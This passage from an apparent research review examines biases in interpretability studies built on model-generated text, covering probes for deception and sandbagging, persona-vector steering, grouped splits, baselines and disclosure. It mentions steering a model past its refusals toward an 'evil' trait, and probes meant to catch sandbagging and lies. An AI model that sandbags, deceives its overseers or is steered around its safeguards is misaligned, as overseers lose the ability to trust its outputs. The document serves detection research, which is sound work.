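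They also applied the first check in the table above. A probe trained directly on sandbagging scored 0.869, so the 8B model's activations did contain information that separated the two classes, but that probe could have used quirks of the multiple-choice format. Restricting the roleplaying probe to about 14 principal components gave more convincing evidence, raising its score on sandbagging to 0.832. Its weights came only from roleplaying examples, although the researchers chose the components using labelled sandbagging examples. The model apparently had a usable signal that the unrestricted roleplaying probe did not detect.

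Kumar's transfer tests used responses that each Gemma model wrote itself, rather than text it had only read, but transfer was still poor. The table shows two of the six transfers, both tested on lies from the MASK benchmark, and the average of all six.

| Studied model | Instructed lies to MASK | Roleplay to MASK | Average of six transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.217 | 0.797 | 0.532 |
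| Gemma 3 4B | 0.215 | 0.854 | 0.545 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.753 | 0.433 | 0.575 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.147 | 0.222 | 0.418 |

The largest model did worst, so a lack of capability is unlikely to be the main cause. (Kumar's second analysis gives higher averages for the two largest models, 0.711 and 0.602, but their order is the same.) *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on sycophantic lies did not generalise to five other kinds of true and false statement, and an 8B Llama model showed a similar pattern.

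*Rift* (2026) finds a deception signal partly shared across model families, prompt formats and languages. The signal still transferred between languages after the researchers padded the honest prompts to match the length of the deceptive ones, but its transfer between model families became more fragile.

### Fifty-three traits in two open models

A wider survey shows how hard it is to tell what a model can't do from what the prompts fail to bring out. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the persona-vector method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They called a trait natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if the model started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. Intractable traits started below 70 and gained less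 than 10, or gave no usable contrast.

| Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Elementary teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent tasks (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Zeng and colleagues examined the trait "evil" most closely. When that word appeared in the system prompt, gpt-oss refused to write any positive examples, so there were none to average into a direction. The researchers then extracted a direction from an existing version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding it to the original model raised its evil score to 61.6, although some responses still ended in refusal after the model reconsidered in its written reasoning.

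The original model could evidently produce the behaviour, so the first result reflected refusal rather than inability. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model already had a specific direction for evil, because it had no random-vector control.

The other intractable traits are harder to explain, because "intractable" covers refusals, blocked contrasts and traits that don't show up in a single reply. Zeng and colleagues describe these cases as mostly clinical failings and traits close to harm, which suggests that safety training is responsible. A model's small size is an unlikely explanation, since the larger model had more intractable traits. But the two models also differ in family and training, and gpt-oss judged all the responses, including its own.

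The prompts probably explain some of the natural traits. The instructions for most trait groups asked for questions that "could potentially trigger responses exhibiting the given trait". One humour question is "Tell me a joke", and gpt-oss was counted as naturally humorous. The questions for the agent traits describe a stalled task or an unhelpful colleague and ask how the model would proceed. Any competent answer is likely to sound resourceful or adaptable, so it is not surprising that all nine traits came out as natural in both models.

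The questions can't explain all of the results, however. The clinician questions were also meant to trigger the traits, yet both models scored low on undesirable ones such as premature reassurance. A psychologist who hadn't seen the steering results judged seven of the 17 clinician traits desirable, and all six traits classed as natural were among those seven. This fits the researchers' view that the models' defaults follow the norms of their training, at least for behaviour towards patients.

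## How can a study detect and limit these biases?

An ordinary held-out test can miss most of the errors described so far, because the test texts share their topics, templates and generator with the training texts. The remedies mostly change which texts a researcher compares. Some take a few minutes of computing and others require a second dataset, but each misses some errors.

### Holding out whole groups

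Hollowell's dataset contains 12 stories for each combination of an emotion and a topic. If a researcher set aside a random quarter of such a dataset for testing, the training set would contain about eight stories with the same emotion and topic as each test story. A probe could then score well by detecting the plot that the generator tends to use for, say, a desperate chef with a bad review.

A study can make its test more independent by assigning whole topics to either the training set or the test set before fitting anything. Barenholtz held out a quarter of the topics, the same ones for every emotion, and took the components for the cleaning step only from neutral dialogues on training topics. Using test topics to choose a layer, a threshold or a set of components weakens that independence. Checkervarty followed a similar rule for conversations, so that the development and evaluation sets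 shared no opening user message.

Researchers can hold out templates and generators in the same way. Hopkins and colleagues held out whole types of lie, and *HalluPeer* tested its classifiers on errors that other models inserted.

A grouped split exposes only shortcuts that differ between groups. If a generator uses the same stock phrases for sadness whatever the topic, holding out topics won't reveal that shortcut. Static word vectors passed the held-out-topic test without a language model. Holding out the generator would expose the shortcut, unless the other generators use the same phrases.

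Grouped splits can also be too demanding. Barenholtz used place names from Wikipedia, with no generator involved, to predict latitude and longitude. On a random split, every method explained 48 to 89 percent of the variance. With each continent held out in turn, every method did worse than guessing the average location. But a linear probe never trained on an African city has to extrapolate to Africa, and it could fail even if the model had a reasonable map. Holding out groups also makes the training data less varied, and a result based on two or three held-out groups is very uncertain.

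### Pairs that share a prompt

When a behaviour appears in a model's reply, researchers can pair each prompt with two replies, one with the behaviour and one without. A classifier that responds only to the prompt gives both replies the same score, so the positive and negative scores have identical distributions and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Checkervarty paired replies to the same request in all six evaluation sets for instruction following, and in three of the four for harmful replies. The fourth took its harmful and harmless replies from different conversations. When Claude Opus 5 audited labels in that set, it rejected about a sixth of them, mostly because they reflected what the user had asked for instead of what the assistant had replied. Pairing makes this mistake easier to notice, because both replies in a pair answer the same request.

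Pairing doesn't control for differences between the replies. In one of the instruction sets, every bad reply was a refusal written from a template. A probe trained on these refusals averaged an AUROC of only 0.56 on the other kinds of failure, which suggests it had learned to recognise the refusals. Researchers should therefore vary the wording of both replies and match their lengths. They should also keep both replies in a pair on the same side of the train-test split.

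The method doesn't work if the concept is a property of the prompt, as with high-stakes situations. The closest substitute is a pair of prompts that differ by the smallest edit that reverses the label. Checkervarty paired conversations that a probe had misclassified with versions edited in this way. Ten rounds of this improved the instruction probes by 0.12 and the high-stakes probes by 0.05 when the attacking model had a description of the evaluation data, but no version of the method beat the best ordinary generated dataset. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of the edited versions from that of the new conversations.

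### Rewriting the style or the concept

Rewriting can separate two properties that occur together in the original text. For harmful prompts, there are four versions to compare:

| Version of the prompt | Expected from a probe for harm | Expected from a probe for phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Flagged | Flagged |
| Harm removed, phrasing kept | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Harm kept, phrasing changed | Flagged | Not flagged |
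| Harm removed, phrasing changed | Not flagged | Not flagged |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the probes. Wang and colleagues tested every version except the one that keeps the harm and changes the phrasing.

The model that rewrites the prompts can also add its own patterns and mistakes. For example, Wang and colleagues gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money" in their instructions to GPT-4o. A probe might flag such a prompt just because it is strange.

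The researcher can put every prompt, including the originals, through the same rewriting model so that all four versions carry that model's habits. The originals get a light paraphrase that keeps both properties. People should also read a sample without knowing which version they have, and judge whether the harm is present and whether the text makes sense. This reading probably takes the most effort, since the rewriting takes little. Even careful rewriting only tests the features that someone thought to change. Sun, Yin and colleagues also found that a text's original author usually remained identifiable after another model had paraphrased it.

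### What neutral text can remove

The emotion studies try to remove confounders after the fact by subtracting the main components of emotionally neutral text. The procedure ranks directions by how much the neutral text varies along them, without using the emotion labels. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) says these components "most likely encode frequency, length, and formatting", but it did not measure what they contain.

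If Claude's angry stories are longer than its calm ones, and length is among the components, the subtraction removes that difference. But the subtraction can miss a style that varies with the label and hardly appears in neutral text. In the earlier worked example, the direction was $d = u + 2.4w$, where $u$ was the concept and $w$ the style. Suppose length and $w$ are both principal components of the neutral text, with length accounting for 60 percent of the variance and $w$ for 2 percent. The usual rule removes components until they cover half the variance, so it removes length and stops. If length is orthogonal to $u$ and $w$, the direction is still $u + 2.4w$, and its cosine with the concept is still 0.38.

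In Barenholtz's results, averaged word vectors still identified the emotions in stories well after the removal of 8 to 12 neutral components. In Hollowell's first study, the second component's correlation with arousal was 0.62 before the subtraction and 0.67 after it, so the arousal result depended little on this step.

Subtraction using neutral stories, as in *Reading Between The Lines*, doesn't fully solve the problem. A neutral story wouldn't mention a clenched jaw, so the direction for clenched jaws would remain. Removing that direction by hand would be risky, because if clenched jaws nearly always accompany anger in the dataset, the direction will contain some of the anger too. Subtraction is easy and worth doing, but the researcher still needs a balanced dataset that includes anger without clenched jaws, such as stories about angry characters with relaxed faces.

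### Baselines and crossed designs

A text-only baseline shows how much of the probe's success the words alone could explain. It should use the same training examples, test examples and performance measure as the probe, and as similar a classifier as possible. It takes little computation, so researchers rarely have a good reason to leave it out.

A study needs to report its baseline on every test set, including the unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues reported their n-gram classifiers only on prompts from the training collections, where both these classifiers and the probes did well, and not on HarmBench and AdvBench, where the probes failed. If the n-gram classifiers had done even worse there, the activations would have been adding some information that generalises.

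A fair comparison also accounts for the number of dimensions. Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 and the static vectors only 300, so the probe has more inputs to use with Llama. Barenholtz therefore reduced the activations to 300 principal components. The share of variance in latitude explained by Llama's activations fell only from 0.88 to 0.86, so the extra dimensions were not the main reason for Llama's advantage.

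Barenholtz then removed from Llama's activations everything a linear map could predict from the static vectors, and the latitude score fell to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions made almost no difference. This test is more informative than comparing two scores because it shows how much of the probe's performance depends on information that the word vectors also contain, but it can't show whether the model computes that information in the same way.

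Comparisons between models also need baselines. In the later study, Hollowell fed the same Claude stories to six versions of Gemma 2, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and fitted linear maps from one model's emotion directions to another's. For emotions left out of the fitting, the maps placed each emotion closest to its own counterpart, with one exception across all fifteen pairs of models. When Hollowell used only the models' input embeddings, the maps matched every held-out emotion correctly for all thirty ordered pairs. Because the six models received identical stories, the shared vocabulary was enough to produce the match, so the match alone doesn't show that the models had each learned the same structure.

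To detect the generator's influence, researchers need a crossed design, in which every studied model is run on every generator's dataset. Adding more studied models can't reveal the influence of text that they all share. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* used a crossed design and, from the results, attributed the difference in arousal to the stories. The smallest version has two generators and two studied models. Each generator writes its dataset only once, but the number of combinations to run and analyse is the number of generators times the number of studied models. A researcher who can add only one condition would learn more about the generator's influence from a second generator than from a second studied model.

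### How many independent texts a dataset contains

Texts on the same topic tend to resemble each other, so a dataset contains less information than its size suggests. Suppose there are $N$ stories with $m$ per topic, each story's score has variance $\sigma^2$, and two stories on the same topic have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average score is then

$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

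The part in brackets is called the design effect. Dividing $N$ by it gives the number of independent stories that would be equally informative. Hollowell's 1,200 stories per emotion come from 100 topics, with 12 stories each. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 11 \times 0.3 = 4.3$, so the 1,200 stories are about as informative as 279 independent ones. The table shows results for other designs.

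| Topics | Stories per topic | Total stories | Equivalent independent stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1,200 | 279 |
| 100 | 24 | 2,400 | 304 |
| 200 | 6 | 1,200 | 480 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Doubling the number of stories on the same topics adds only 25 to the effective total, while spreading the original 1,200 over twice as many topics adds about 200. With 100 topics, the effective total can never exceed $100/0.3$, or about 333.

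The true correlation could be much lower than 0.3, and it depends on what the researcher is measuring. Every emotion in Hollowell's study uses the same topics, so subtracting the overall mean removes anything a topic adds equally to all the emotions and leaves only the effects specific to one emotion and topic. Barenholtz's test stories show little sign of clustering. With GloVe vectors, the accuracy was 41.5 percent, and resampling whole topics gave an interval of 36 to 48 percent, which is no wider than the interval of about 34 to 49 percent from treating the 188 stories as independent. However, that dataset had at most one story for each emotion and topic, and 25 test topics are too few for a precise estimate.

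Resampling topics is therefore a better default than assuming a correlation. Hollowell's later study resampled individual stories and found a standard deviation of only 0.003 in the correlations with valence. If the design effect were 4.3, the standard error of a simple average would be about twice what it would be if the stories were treated as independent. Even doubled, 0.003 would be small compared with the uncertainty from having human ratings for only 45 emotions.

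#### Adding generators

None of these intervals includes the uncertainty that comes from using one generator. Suppose each generator's habits push a result off by some amount with variance $\tau^2$, and that the errors of any two generators have a correlation of $r$. Averaging over $G$ generators leaves a variance of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{G}\,\big[1 + (G-1)r\big].$$

With four generators whose habits are unrelated, the variance falls to a quarter of its original value. If $r$ is 0.8, it falls by only 15 percent, and if the generators all make the same error, it doesn't fall at all. *Artificial Hivemind* indicates that models from different companies may share more habits than expected. Each generator should also write both sides of the contrast. If one writes the positive examples and another the negative ones, the differences between the generators become a new confounder.

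In Checkervarty's experiments with the larger general-prompt datasets, pooling text from several generators improved the high-stakes probes from 0.884 with one generator to 0.933 with four. More text from a single generator probably wouldn't have produced this gain, since none of the four exceeded 0.900 with 590 conversations and their scores had nearly levelled off by then. For instruction following, pooling changed the result by no more than 0.014. Checkervarty didn't measure how similar the generators' habits were, so it is unclear whether that similarity explains the difference between the two tasks.

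### Human-written and logged prompts

The most direct way to find out whether a result depends on generated text is to test it on a comparison set that no model wrote. This set can be small. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding 32 examples from the evaluation sources to their generated training data improved their high-stakes probe. Even with 256 examples from those sources, a probe trained on both the examples and the generated data did better than one trained on the examples alone.

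Privacy measures can introduce artefacts. Hollowell applied Gemma's emotion directions to public text that included LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of logged conversations in which placeholders such as "NAME_1" replace people's names. For 36 of the 171 emotions, the strongest activation in the whole collection fell on the digit in a placeholder. Eight of the ten directions in the joy family peaked on the same digit in the same conversation. The placeholders may not fully explain this, because earlier research found that models partly summarise sentiment at names and punctuation. Still, a classifier could distinguish these logs from generated prompts just by detecting placeholders, so researchers should use the same placeholders in both sets.

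Logged text also has no labels, and labeling it with a model, as McKenzie and colleagues did, brings back some of the dependence that the comparison was meant to avoid. Checkervarty later had Claude Opus 5 audit contested examples from ToolACE, one of McKenzie and colleagues' evaluation sets, and the model rejected about a fifth of the labels. ToolACE is also synthetic, unlike the other sets McKenzie and colleagues used, so a dataset from outside a study isn't necessarily written by people.

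Rare behaviours are the hardest to study this way. If one conversation in 1,000 shows a behaviour, finding 300 examples means labelling about 300,000 conversations. Researchers usually use equal numbers of conversations with and without the behaviour instead, but this can make a detector look more useful than it is. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes cases when it raised false alarms on 1 percent of the others. About 98 percent of its alarms would be correct on a balanced set, but only about 4 percent would be if one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes. A balanced set is fine for comparing generated and human text, as long as the study also reports what the results imply at a realistic frequency.

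### What a paper should disclose

Other researchers can run many of these checks later if the paper reports enough detail, including the generator's exact version, because companies update their models. Hollowell gives the dated version, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, reprints the prompts in full, and lists which choices came from the original study and which were new.

Prompts should include the parts that change from one request to the next. Checkervarty's general prompt, for example, listed 25 opening lines that the generator had already used and had to avoid. Without that list, the same prompt might produce a more repetitive dataset.

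Papers should also report what the researchers rejected and why, including stories that a judge model scored too low and questions that failed limit testing. In the Qwen story corpus that Barenholtz used, the original design had one story per topic for every emotion, but filtering left some emotions with more than twice as many stories as others. The emotions no longer covered the same topics equally, so the directions could have partly reflected differences in topic. A reader couldn't have noticed this from the final number of stories alone.

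Researchers can also choose among many layers, components and measures after seeing the results, and fixing the analysis in advance limits this. For the later study, Hollowell registered the main measures, the predicted directions and the smallest differences that would count. One prediction was that the leading component would account for more of the variance in larger models, but it accounted for less, and the paper reports this. Registration doesn't remove biases that the generator introduces into the prompts, but it makes it harder to keep only the results that happen to look convincing.

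The generated text is the most useful thing to release. Because Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories, any difference between Hollowell's results and theirs could come from the models or from the stories. With the original text, other researchers could run a baseline, count the topics or have a second model rewrite a sample, even after the company withdrew the model that wrote it.
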